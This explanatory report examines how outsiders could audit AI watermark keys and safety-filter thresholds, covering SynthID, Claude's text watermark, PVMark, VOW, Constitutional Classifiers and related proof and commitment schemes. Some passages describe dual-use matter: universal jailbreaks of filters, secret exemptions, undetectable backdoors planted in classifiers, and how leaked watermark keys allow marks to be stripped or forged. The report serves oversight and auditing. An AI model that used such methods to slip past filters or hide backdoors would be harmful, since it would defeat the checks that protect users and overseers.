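Google had watermarked over 10 billion items by May 2025, when it first showed a detector website to a limited group, according to its *SynthID Detector*. By May 2026 its count was over 100 billion images and videos. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported more than 180 billion in October 2026. All three figures are Google's own, and the last two imply more than half a billion new items a day.

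Google opened the detector to the public on 7 October 2026, the day Kohli (2026) announced it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. It accepts images, video and audio, but not text. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists the companies whose marks it recognises as Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, with Apple to follow "soon". In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) had also named the speech-synthesis company ElevenLabs as a partner.

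According to the detector's help text, it can in very rare cases flag content that nobody marked. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the launch documents give no error rates. The best published figure comes from DeepMind's own tests of SynthID-O, the image version it offers to partners. With the false-positive rate set at 0.1 per cent, the detector recognised 99.72 per cent of marked images after a range of edits, though this figure may not apply to the public website.

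Outsiders would find it hard to measure the false-alarm rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one file in a thousand, a tester must check about 3,000 unmarked files without a false alarm. The website sets daily limits, and its terms forbid bulk checks by software.

### Who holds the keys

Companies can share a watermarking method without sharing a key. Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, but Anthropic uses its own key and says another developer's watermark would use a different key. It also says firms selling AI-detection software don't have its key.

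Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text marks. The marks also appear when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the page does not say who holds the key then. The software needs the key every time it generates a token, so the key or something equivalent must be available wherever the model runs. The cloud companies' staff may well be unable to read it, but an auditor could reasonably ask how many copies exist.

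Less is public about SynthID's image partners. According to Simons, Google's Gemini app recognises only marks made with Google's tools, and OpenAI's checking website recognises only OpenAI's. Each company may have its own encoder and decoder, or they may all use the same ones, with a label inside the mark that names the company so that each checker can ignore the others' marks. Either arrangement would fit what users see. Google's new website reads the marks of all four companies, so it must either be able to decode them itself or send files to the other companies' detectors. Neither Simons nor Rijo says which.

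Tests from outside cannot fill these gaps. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes a week in September 2026 spent testing, without the key, whether Claude's text carries a watermark. A published test, run in ten configurations, found no watermark in text from a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a pattern in that model's text but none in text from two related models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. However, the first model refused 44 per cent of the requests, and the refusals were unevenly spread, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance.

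Anthropic later began watermarking the two related models, and one of them then showed a pattern of the same size. This supports the watermark as the explanation, although Desyatirikov also found a shift that large in an open model with no watermark. If outsiders can barely confirm that a watermark exists, they cannot work out how someone chose its key.

### A secret that users know about

The number d behind Dual EC and a watermark key each let their holder see structure in a sequence that looks random to everyone else. The existence of d was a scandal because the standard never mentioned it and whoever held it could read the private traffic of people who trusted the generator. A company that watermarks its output, by contrast, announces that it holds a key and uses it to recognise that output. This comparison is an inference, since the research on watermarks addresses other questions.

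An auditor can usefully ask whether a watermark key is random, who has copies, what information the mark carries, and whether the company runs the detector honestly. Asking whether somebody holds a secret, as people did about Q, would reveal nothing, because the key is secret by design. Publishing the key would answer some of the first four questions but would defeat the mark, because anyone who knew the pattern could remove it from marked text or add it to other text.

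A predictable key has the same effect as a published one. If a developer derived the key from a product name or a date, the watermark would still seem to work normally, because detection only requires the same key that was used to embed it.

Undeclared copies of a watermark key weaken the watermark as evidence. Luan and colleagues point out that a positive result is evidence that a text came from a company's system only if nobody uses the key outside that system and its detector. Someone with an extra copy could also test other people's writing privately, without the access limits or logs of the company's detector.

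A watermark can carry more than the fact that an AI system produced the content. Thirty-three bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. SynthID-O hides 136 bits in an image, which Rijo describes as a way to tell deployments or customers apart. DeepMind's paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes adapting the payload to "different generative models, users and deployment scenarios", where "users" may mean kinds of user rather than individuals. Heise's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* describes a harmless use for a unique identifier in a watermark, which is to restore a picture's original metadata after someone has stripped it. An identifier precise enough for that could also be used to trace the picture to the account that made it.

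Anthropic says nothing in its text mark or key could reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. A plain green-list mark cannot carry a message, because it only shows whether the pattern is present. But a company could trace users by assigning each of them a different key and checking which key matches a text.

With a million keys and an alarm level of 4, an unmarked text would match about 30 keys by chance. With the level raised to 5.66, the score in the example above, fewer than one unmarked text in a hundred would match any key. A few hundred words could therefore be enough to identify one user among a million. Nothing suggests that Anthropic does this, but an auditor needs to know how many keys a company uses as well as what each mark encodes.

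The detector raises a different problem, because the company that runs it may have an interest in the result. The company might not want to admit that its model wrote a harmful text, or might want to claim a text that a rival's model wrote. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a company that sues over unauthorised use of its model and offers a watermark as evidence. The court must either take the company's word for the detector's result or ask for the key, which might then leak.

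### Fixing the key before anyone uses it

Watching a company's computer produce random-looking digits proves little, so it helps if the auditor takes part in generating the key. The company first draws a random string and publishes a commitment to it. The auditor then draws a second string and gives it to the company, which hashes the two together to make the key. The company can't steer the result, because it committed to its own string before seeing the auditor's. The auditor doesn't learn the key, because the company's string stays secret.

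Two parties who don't trust each other can use a standard technique to generate a key together, and the key is random if either of them chose at random. Applying this to watermark keys is a suggestion, not a description of what any company does. The technique cannot prevent someone from copying the key. A tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it can make copying harder, but a model that serves millions of people from many data centres would need many such devices or some other way to distribute the key.

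The company should then publish a commitment to the finished key before using it. The false-positive calculation assumes that nobody chose the key with a particular text in mind. At an alarm level of 4, about one key in 30,000 would make any given 200-word text look marked. A company that could still choose its key during a dispute might search for one that made the disputed text look marked, just as a dishonest designer might search through seeds for a weak curve. A commitment dated before the text existed rules this out.

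Luan and colleagues describe a public document of this kind, which they call a setup record. The company signs and publishes it before marking anything. The record identifies the company, commits it to one key, and names the system whose output the company promises to mark. It also fixes every detail of the detector: how it splits text into tokens, how many earlier tokens it uses, the share of green tokens, how it treats repetitions, and the statistical test with its alarm level.

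If a company could adjust these details after seeing a text, it could turn a narrow miss into a detection or the reverse. It could also test a text against several records and report only the result it wanted, so Luan and colleagues say the auditor must decide which record applies before testing. A setup record does not have to state how the company chose the key, and it would be just as valid if the key were predictable.

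### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment shows that a company has settled on a key, but not that it used the same key when it ran the detector. A zero-knowledge proof can show that it did, without revealing the key.

The points from the Dual EC example are enough to show how this is possible. On the 19-point curve, Q is (9, 16), P is (5, 1), and the secret d is 4, because 4Q = P. Someone who knows d can prove it without disclosing it:

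1. The prover picks a random number r, say 5, and sends the point R = 5Q = (16, 13).
2. The checker picks a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The prover answers with t = r + cd = 5 + 3 × 4 = 17.
4. The checker calculates 17Q, which is (7, 6), and R + 3P, which is also (7, 6). Since they match, the checker accepts.

On this curve, multipliers wrap around at 19, so an answer of 20 would count as 1. Someone who doesn't know d can prepare R to answer one particular challenge, but not two. Their chance of guessing the right challenge is 1 in 19 here, and about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ on a curve like P-256.

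The checker learns nothing about d, because anyone could produce an equally convincing record without it by picking the challenge and the answer first, then computing the R that makes the final check succeed. The checker is persuaded by the exchange only because the prover had to send R before receiving the challenge.

If anyone knew the secret number relating the real P and Q, they could use this method to prove that they knew it without revealing it. But the method shows only that someone knows a secret, so it cannot show that a company has no second copy of its watermark key.

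General-purpose proof systems extend the idea to whole computations. A programmer translates the computation into a long list of equations, and the prover shows that some hidden value satisfies them all. For a green-list detector, the hidden value is the key, and the equations describe the hashing and counting.

### PVMark

Duan and colleagues built PVMark to make detection checkable for existing watermarks. A company first publishes a hash of its key as a commitment. When it later tests a text, it reports the number of green tokens and a proof that it counted them correctly using the committed key. The text and the rules are public, so anyone checking the result can calculate the score from the count. The company cannot disown a harmful text by running the detector with a different key, because the proof would not match the commitment.

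The original green-list method shuffles the entire vocabulary at each position, and proving that this was done correctly takes a lot of computation. PVMark instead hashes the key, the previous token and the current token into one large number, and counts the token as green if the number falls below a fixed limit. The detector then needs only one short calculation per token. But the company also has to mark its text by the new rule, so the proofs would not cover text it had already marked the old way.

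The method works only if the hash produces numbers spread evenly over the range the proof system uses. Duan and colleagues tested six hash functions. Three widely used ones, including SHA-256, failed because their 256-bit results don't fit that range. Three newer ones, designed for such proofs, passed about 99 per cent of the tests. To explain why they wanted cryptographic hash functions, the researchers cite the 2015 edition of NIST's standard for random number generators, from which Dual EC had been removed.

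They adapted three watermarks: Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list, SynthID-Text, and Segment-Watermark, which hides a message in the text. Of the four proof systems they compared, Nova was the fastest for long texts. It checks a text in batches and combines the checks, so the company has to complete only one full proof. The shortest times they report for preparing and producing a proof are as follows.

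| Watermark | Tokens checked | Approximate time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 200 | 16 |
| Green list | 2,000 | 30 |
| SynthID-Text | 200 | 32 |
| SynthID-Text | 2,000 | 175 |
| Segment-Watermark | 1,920, in six parallel parts | 75 |

SynthID-Text takes longer because each token needs 30 pseudorandom values instead of one. Checking a proof took at most two seconds with any of the systems. For a green-list text of 200 tokens, the proof was between 0.8 and 14 kilobytes, depending on the system, which is small enough to email.

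The times come from a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. They would be short enough for a lawsuit or a spot check, but routine use would require many more servers. Google says that people check a million files for SynthID marks every day. At 16 seconds each, proofs for a million texts a day would keep about 185 such servers busy.

In the version of Segment-Watermark that Duan and colleagues tested, a text holds a message of six parts, each four bits long. This allows nearly 17 million different messages, enough to assign a different one to each customer of a large service. PVMark can prove that the company read a particular message correctly, but not that the text contains no other pattern hidden with another key.

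A PVMark proof doesn't show how the company chose its key. A company could commit to a key of all zeros, or one supplied by an intelligence agency, and every proof would still be valid. A proof also doesn't show that the company watermarks all its output or that its alarm level is sensible.

The same tools could also connect the key in use to its origin. If a company and an auditor had made the key jointly from two strings, as described above, the company could later prove in zero knowledge that its committed key was the hash of both. PVMark doesn't include this step, but it already proves calculations of the same kind.

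### Private texts and public keys

PVMark treats the text as public, so it is poorly suited to an organisation that wants to check confidential documents. The 2026 system VOW hides the text from the company and the key from the organisation. In effect, the organisation turns each token, joined to the two before it, into a point on a curve and multiplies that point by a random number before sending it to the company. The company multiplies the result by its secret key and returns it with a proof, much like the one in the 19-point example, that it used the key from its setup record. The organisation then removes its random number and can see which tokens are green.

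Luan and colleagues found that a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds of computation. The detector found 99.4 per cent of watermarked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six in a million unmarked ones. The company can refuse to answer, but a false answer would fail the check. The organisation can also keep the exchange, so a reviewer with the text can confirm the result years later without contacting the company.

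One drawback is that users learn the colour of every token they ask about, which is more than a yes or no. Luan and colleagues show that someone could use these answers to get a positive result for text that the company's model never wrote. The detector also works poorly on text that another model has rewritten. As with PVMark, a company would have to adopt a new marking rule.

Both systems still need the company to take part in every test. Publicly detectable watermarks avoid this by using a pair of keys, as digital signatures do. The company marks text with a private key, and anyone can check it with the public one. An early scheme by Fairoze and others hides a digital signature in the text, which takes about 1,000 tokens. When Luan and colleagues tried it on a small model, the scheme detected 97.4 per cent of marked texts of that length, but the model's score on a set of maths problems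 fell from 81 per cent to about 1 per cent.

In *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the company signs a short payload and lists it in a public register, so as to avoid hiding a long signature in the text. Each token in the text counts as a weak vote for or against part of the payload, and anyone can add up the votes and compare them with the register. The system recognised at least 29 of 30 marked texts under each of eight kinds of editing, and accepted none of the unmarked ones. With so few texts, the test could easily have missed a false-positive rate of several per cent.

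Fu and colleagues distinguish public detection from public verifiability. If everything needed to detect a mark is public, others may be able to imitate the mark, and detection would then no longer prove where the text came from. They warn that their system may have this weakness for payloads that the company has already signed. A public register would at least let outsiders see how many payloads exist. If the register had an entry for every customer, it would be hard to maintain that the mark identified nobody.

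### What a key's record should contain

A derivation record for a watermark key needs a public part and a confidential part. The setup record that Luan and colleagues propose is a good basis for the public part. Most details of the key's origin and handling belong in the confidential part, for which NIST's guidance on cryptographic keys is the better model. The combination in the table is an inference from both sources.

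| Entry | Evidence an auditor could ask for | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the key, dated before first use | The published commitment | Whether all output carries the mark |
| How the company generated the key | Witness statements and the auditor's own random string | Little, if the auditor's string was random |
| Copies and access | Custody logs and an inspection of the systems that run the model | Whether somebody made an unlogged copy |
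| Number of keys, and what each is for | Texts from many accounts, all proved against one commitment | Whether a second pattern exists |
| Length and meaning of any payload | The code that applies the mark | Whether that code is what the service runs |
| Detector rule and measured false-positive rate | A repeat test on fresh unmarked text | How well the test texts represent real ones |
| Replacement or leak of the key | A chained log of changes | Whether the company noticed every leak |

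To test whether a company uses the same watermark key for every customer, an auditor could collect texts through ordinary accounts that the company cannot recognise as the auditor's. The company would then prove that all the texts contain the pattern of the same committed key. If it had given each customer a different key, the texts would fail the test. The company could still have added a second, secret pattern, and probably only an inspection of the watermarking software would reveal it.

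The entry for replacements matters more than it would for an ordinary encryption key. Replacing a leaked watermark key protects only text the company produces afterwards. Text it has already released still carries the old pattern, so the company has to keep the old key to recognise that text. But from the date of the leak, a match with the old key is much weaker evidence that the company produced the text. The record therefore has to show when the company used each key, and the public part should state when a key stopped being reliable.

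## Safety-filter thresholds and how they can be checked

A threshold is simpler than a watermark key. It is usually a single number, the developer picks it deliberately, and knowing it gives nobody special power. The developer has to explain why it is 0.90 and not 0.80, based on what the filter does with a score and which mistakes the developer would rather make.

### From a score to an action

The simplest filter has a single threshold, but large developers describe filters with several stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out the one that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it works as follows:

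1. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, a larger classifier scores the exchange too.
3. The software combines the scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.
4. If the combined score passes a second threshold, the filter refuses the request.

A developer can loosen a filter by changing the weights, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the probe score is 2 and the classifier score is −1 (these scores can be negative). With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, so a second threshold of 0.5 blocks the exchange and a threshold of 1 lets it through. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the combined score is −0.1, and the exchange passes at either threshold.

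OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different, two-stage filter. Fast classifiers flag conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For those conversations, a reasoning model assigns the answer to a category in a written list of threats and blocks it if that category is high-risk. Part of the boundary therefore depends on the wording of a policy, which an auditor who asked only for a numerical threshold would miss.

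The following figures are invented. A filter handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its developer is choosing between two settings.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 (95%) | 80 (80%) |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | about 5,000 (0.5%) | about 500 (0.05%) |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 1.9% | 13.8% |

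The strict setting stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each additional harmful request stopped. A developer who prefers it is in effect deciding that missing one harmful request is at least as bad as blocking 300 harmless ones. That seems reasonable if the filter screens for bioweapon instructions, but much less so if it screens for swear words.

Even at the loose setting, six of every seven blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, two-thirds of those blocked at the strict setting would be harmful, with the same error rates. A developer's claim that most of its filter's flags are correct therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many of the test requests were harmful.

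### What developers disclose

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on these filters, reported that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from its chat service. That is an increase of 19 refused conversations, so the true figure could easily have been 0.25 or 0.55 points. The filters also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

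In the later paper, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several experimental filters so that each refused 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. Anyone with one of these filters could use this rule to recover its threshold. The main text gives neither the resulting scores nor a reason for choosing 0.1 per cent. On Anthropic's own traffic, two filters set this way refused 0.073 and 0.038 per cent of requests, so a quoted rate applies only to the data that produced it.

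The finished system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests in a month-long trial in December 2025, during which it scored live traffic without acting on it. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05 per cent and may have been well below it.

Misses are harder to measure. People spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious weakness. This shows how much work an attack takes, but not what share of ordinary harmful requests gets through.

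In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flags a request, a weaker model answers instead, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure also includes both correct and mistaken flags, and it cannot be compared with the 0.05 per cent because a session can contain many requests.

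Anthropic said it wanted to release the model quickly and safely, so it tuned the filters cautiously and accepted that they would catch harmless requests. It rerouted most biology and chemistry requests, whatever their purpose.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that customers pay for some requests that the filters block before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Anthropic has evidently measured these rates, but the page doesn't give them, so customers charged for a wrongly blocked request can't learn from it how often that happens.

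OpenAI published more conventional test results in its 2025 system card for GPT-5. It reported that its topic classifier found 96.0 per cent of biology conversations, and that 73.7 per cent of the conversations it flagged were about biology. On a deliberately difficult test, the reasoning model behind the classifier found 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content, and 64.7 per cent of its flags were correct. OpenAI said it chose this balance because it preferred to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if it sometimes blocked safe ones.

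OpenAI ran those tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat them for GPT-5 because the monitors were the same. But a monitor's error rates depend on the text it checks, and a new model may produce different answers.

The GPT-6 Astra card includes an outside test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The model and its safeguards together refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 1 per cent for Sol. OpenAI had changed the model as well as its safeguards, so the figures cannot show what any threshold contributed, although both increases look like the effect of a stricter one.

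Google lets programmers who build products on its Gemini models choose how much harmful content to block. Its guide *Safety settings* describes named levels such as "Block few", which stops only content with a high probability of being harmful. A company writing dialogue for a video game might accept more dangerous content than others would. The adjustable filters are off by default, which Google justifies by the models' "inherent safety". Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists the four adjustable categories as harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Protections against the worst harms, such as child exploitation, are always on.

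A level's name doesn't give the score at which "medium" becomes "high", or how often the filter is wrong at that level. The level may also be based on more than one score. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the default method on the company's cloud platform is based on both how likely content is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be.

### What can go wrong with a threshold

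A developer can set or change a safety filter's threshold in ways that users would object to, although a threshold has no secret behind it like the one behind Dual EC's Q. None of the developers compares its filters with Dual EC, so the parallels that follow are inferences.

A developer can raise the first threshold in a two-stage filter to save money, since fewer exchanges then reach the expensive classifier. A developer can also pick whichever setting looks best on the test it plans to publish. Cunningham and colleagues did something like this when they combined pairs of classifiers, choosing the weights for each pair that worked best against the same attacks they used to report the results. This probably made little difference, because equal weights were nearly as good for the best pair, but readers can judge that only because the researchers disclosed how they chose the weights.

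An average refusal rate can also hide which users are wrongly refused most often. At the same 0.1 per cent refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A developer could report an accurate average even if chemists were refused far more often than other users.

People sometimes dispute what a filter is for. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov objected to a Fable 5 safeguard aimed at people developing advanced language models. According to mkotlikov, Anthropic wrote in its system card that the safeguard would make the model less effective without telling the user, which mkotlikov called sabotage of potential competitors. Anthropic's help page now lists the same category among those where users are meant to see the switch to another model. Anthropic had disclosed the original safeguard in a document, but a user who received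 a poor answer couldn't have told whether the safeguard had caused it.

Default thresholds also change. An earlier version of Google's guide listed "Block some" as the default for every category, which blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm. A later version listed "Block none" as the default in most categories for newer stable models, and the adjustable filters are now off by default. Google published each default, but a programmer who had never chosen a threshold could have lost the filter by moving to a newer model.

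An update may not reach everyone at once either. Anthropic's help page lists a change to its biology classifier on 6 August 2026 for the company's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. In the interim, the same request to the same model could be checked by different filters depending on where the customer bought access.

The closest counterpart to a backdoor is an undeclared exemption, because it gives particular people a power that nobody else expects them to have. Declared exemptions are common and often sensible. Anthropic offers selected security organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme for vetted defenders, GPT-6 Astra completed 92 per cent of a set of tasks that involved writing demonstration attacks on software flaws, compared with 2.4 per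 cent under the ordinary settings. A secret exemption that large would be valuable to whoever held it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from outside AI safety. A tax office buys a fraud detector from a company that has hidden a list of favoured people in it, and the detector never flags their returns. The detector could still be 90 per cent accurate overall, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the list.

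### The case for secrecy

Developers have a reasonable argument for withholding details of their filters, since someone who knows exactly where a boundary lies can craft inputs that fall just inside it. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its GPT-6 Astra card as a public summary of an internal report that also contains "information potentially useful to attackers".

OpenAI's tests support this up to a point. Its internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which the company says gave them a significant advantage in finding weaknesses. OpenAI also told outside testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so that they could search more systematically than ordinary users.

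But those advantages came from policies, reasoning and detailed feedback, and a threshold alone is much less useful. Knowing that a filter acts at 0.90 doesn't help an attacker who can't see the scores requests receive. Attackers also learn something from every refusal, whether or not the developer publishes the threshold. The threshold matters more if attackers have a copy of the classifier, or one very like it, because they can then calculate scores themselves.

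The argument for secrecy is also stronger for some parts of a record than for others. An attacker gains little from a false-positive rate, the name of the person who approved a setting, or the date of a change. Anthropic published the weights in its scoring formula, the design of both stages, and two kinds of attack that had bypassed its earlier filters. A list of exempt customers is more sensitive than the threshold, since attackers could use it to see whose accounts are worth stealing.

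The developer can give an auditor the sensitive parts in confidence. OpenAI, for example, does not publish the biological attack scenarios it uses to test its safeguards, but it showed them to selected outsiders for comment. A developer can therefore keep a record without revealing its sensitive parts to attackers, but the public has to rely on someone else to read those parts.

### What a threshold's record would contain

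The best protection against a convenient choice of threshold is to fix the rule for setting it before seeing the results, as with a public constant. For example, a developer could announce that it will use the lowest threshold at which the filter blocks no more than 0.5 per cent of the harmless requests in a named dataset. The threshold can then be calculated from the filter and the data. Cunningham and colleagues' use of WildChat comes close to this. The developer still chooses the dataset and the target, so it has to record its reasons for both.

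The entries below are invented and describe the strict setting from the earlier example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Filter and rule | Version 4.2, identified by a hash of its files; block at a combined score of 0.90 or more |
| Test data | 200,000 harmless requests from March, including 20,000 from scientists; 2,000 harmful requests, half of them from attackers whose work was not used in training |
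| Target error rates | Block at most 0.5% of harmless requests; catch at least 95% of harmful ones |
| Alternative rejected | 0.97, which wrongly blocked only 0.05% but missed four times as many harmful requests |
| Reason | For this subject, one miss is worse than 300 wrongly blocked requests |
| Approval | Head of safeguards, 3 April; target fixed on 20 March |
| Exemptions | 41 vetted laboratories, threshold 0.97, review due in October |
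| Changes | 6 August: version 4.3 installed, threshold recalculated as 0.88 on the same test data |

The last entry includes the filter's version as well as the new threshold because retraining changes what a score means (see the first section).

Developers can easily leave out the threshold they rejected, but readers need it to assess most of the judgement behind the choice. If a developer reports only that its filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests, readers can't know that it could have avoided wrongly blocking 4,500 people in a million by missing 15 more harmful requests. Anthropic said openly that it tuned Fable 5's filters cautiously, but that statement doesn't include how many harmless requests a less cautious setting would have let through.

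### Checking the record

An auditor can start by replaying test requests through the filter and counting the errors. The two settings in the example are easy to tell apart because, out of 10,000 harmless requests, the strict one should block about 50 and the loose one about 5. Smaller changes take more data to detect. An auditor would need about a thousand harmful test requests to notice reliably that the share caught had slipped from 95 to 93 per cent.

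The auditor should use requests the developer has never seen, since a developer could train the filter on a known test. Keeping those requests secret can be difficult. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent organisations that tried to test Claude Fable 5 withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep prompts for 30 days. Anthropic says it does not train new models on the retained data, but a tester who has spent months writing secret questions may not want to depend on that. The alternatives are to write new requests for every audit or to run the filter on a computer the developer cannot read.

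Replaying requests through an ordinary account can also measure the wrong filter. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and an auditor who sends a thousand requests about pathogens is likely to look risky. The filter would then seem stricter than it is for a new customer. Spreading the requests over many accounts would help, but inspecting the servers would give a clearer answer.

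The filter an auditor tests may differ from the one customers get, even when the developer helps arrange the test and wants the two to match. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for many different requests. According to the model's system card, OpenAI then made several changes, but the version it supplied for retesting had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Nobody suggests that this was deliberate.

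A developer can narrow that gap by publishing a single dated commitment to the filter's files, threshold, scoring rule and list of exemptions before putting the filter into service. The developer could not then replace an embarrassing threshold in the record, or add a favoured customer to the list and claim the customer had always been on it.

The auditor also needs evidence that the service ran the committed filter. The operator can provide some by logging the score, threshold and action for every request. Any request that scored above the threshold and still went through should match a listed exemption. Checking millions of entries this way takes little computation. But the check assumes that the logged scores are accurate, and a dishonest operator could log a low score for a request it wanted to let through.

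The auditor can test the scores by rerunning the committed filter on a random sample of logged requests. The developer must first commit to the log, for instance by publishing its hash, so that it cannot correct false entries after learning which ones the auditor has picked. If the developer had falsified 1 per cent of the entries, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a developer favouring a single customer might need to falsify only ten entries in a million, and 300 checks would almost certainly miss them.

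Rerunning the filter takes no more computation than the original run, but the auditor has to see the filter and the users' requests. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle avoid this by showing that the committed filter produced a given score, while keeping the weights and the request secret. The comparison with the threshold would be easier to prove than the score itself, which requires proving every step of the classifier's calculation.

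Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a classifier with four billion weights performs about eight billion operations for each token. PVMark, the watermark system in the previous section, took about 16 seconds to prove one short hash calculation for each of 200 tokens. The two kinds of proof are too different to scale up the times directly, but the difference in scale suggests that proving every request would take far more computing time than running the filter itself.

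A linear probe needs only about 377,000 operations per token on a model with 27 billion weights, but a proof that covered only the probe would not show that the internal activity it read from the main model was genuine. Extending the proof to the main model would add about 54 billion operations per token, by the same method of estimation. For now, proofs seem more practical for a few disputed decisions than for routine traffic, where an auditor with access could check a larger sample with much less computation.

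### The filter's own weights

The threshold is one undisclosed number, and the classifier that produces the score may contain billions more, called weights. A training program sets the weights by starting with random numbers and adjusting them to fit examples. A derivation record for the weights would therefore list the training data, the program and its settings. A checker would repeat the training or verify a proof that it produced the weights.

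Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing may not reveal a backdoor in a classifier. They consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could deliver one that works well in every test, yet keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details. The researchers mention Dual EC as a reason people worry about backdoors in cryptography.

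They prove two main results, both under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The first is that somebody can alter any kind of classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered version and the original disagree. An auditor without the key therefore can't feasibly detect the change by testing, but one who could read the classifier's code might still notice something odd in it.

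The second result rules out inspection too, but for a much narrower group of models. For two simple types of classifier, an auditor can have all the weights and training data and still be unable to tell a clean model from a backdoored one. This backdoor is more fragile in one respect, because comparing a single altered input with its original is enough to reveal the secret.

Neither result shows that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial safety filter. The second has not been proved for the large language models that companies now use to build their filters, and extending it from loan applications to conversations is an extrapolation. If a filter did contain such a backdoor, the holder of the key could make a harmful request look harmless. The threshold would then be irrelevant because the score would already be wrong, yet the published error rates would all still be accurate.

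In the second construction, the company uses the agreed training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers at the start, so a proof that it ran the right program on the right data would succeed. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the customer supplies the random numbers, the company proves that it drew them properly, or several parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The last is close to the joint procedure suggested for watermark keys in the previous section. The researchers warn that proving that the training was done correctly takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that none of these remedies helps much when the customer also relies on the company to design the training.

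Retraining the finished model a little doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. The researchers show how to build one that survives it. They also consider averaging the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This can cancel the effect of a small planted change, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the change might be.

The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes a way to remove backdoors without looking for them. The researchers compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a calculator that gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of sums. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the calculator to work out x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two answers. The random number cancels out. Each attempt takes three calculations,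 so it goes wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. If the user repeats the process with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

Rigging the calculator to get one particular sum wrong does not prevent this, because the user never asks for that sum directly. The researchers extend the idea to classifiers and prove that it works without access to the weights.

The method works only if the answers to random questions determine the answer to the real one, as they do for addition because x + y equals (x + u) + (y − u). The proofs therefore assume that the correct answers at least approximately follow one of a few known mathematical patterns, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has found such a pattern for whether a conversation is harmful.

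## Who can require records of these parameters

In 2020, members of Congress wrote to Juniper to ask who had generated its Q. Juniper withheld the details as proprietary, and the members could not compel an answer by letter. Some AI developers face stronger demands, because several laws and one voluntary agreement now require them to document their safeguards.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can read the record | What follows a refusal |
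|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (marking AI output) | Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video | National authorities, on request | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Makers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | National authorities and, for some products, an outside certifier | The same maximum |
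| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers of these models, with extra duties for the most capable | The EU's AI Office | The same maximum |
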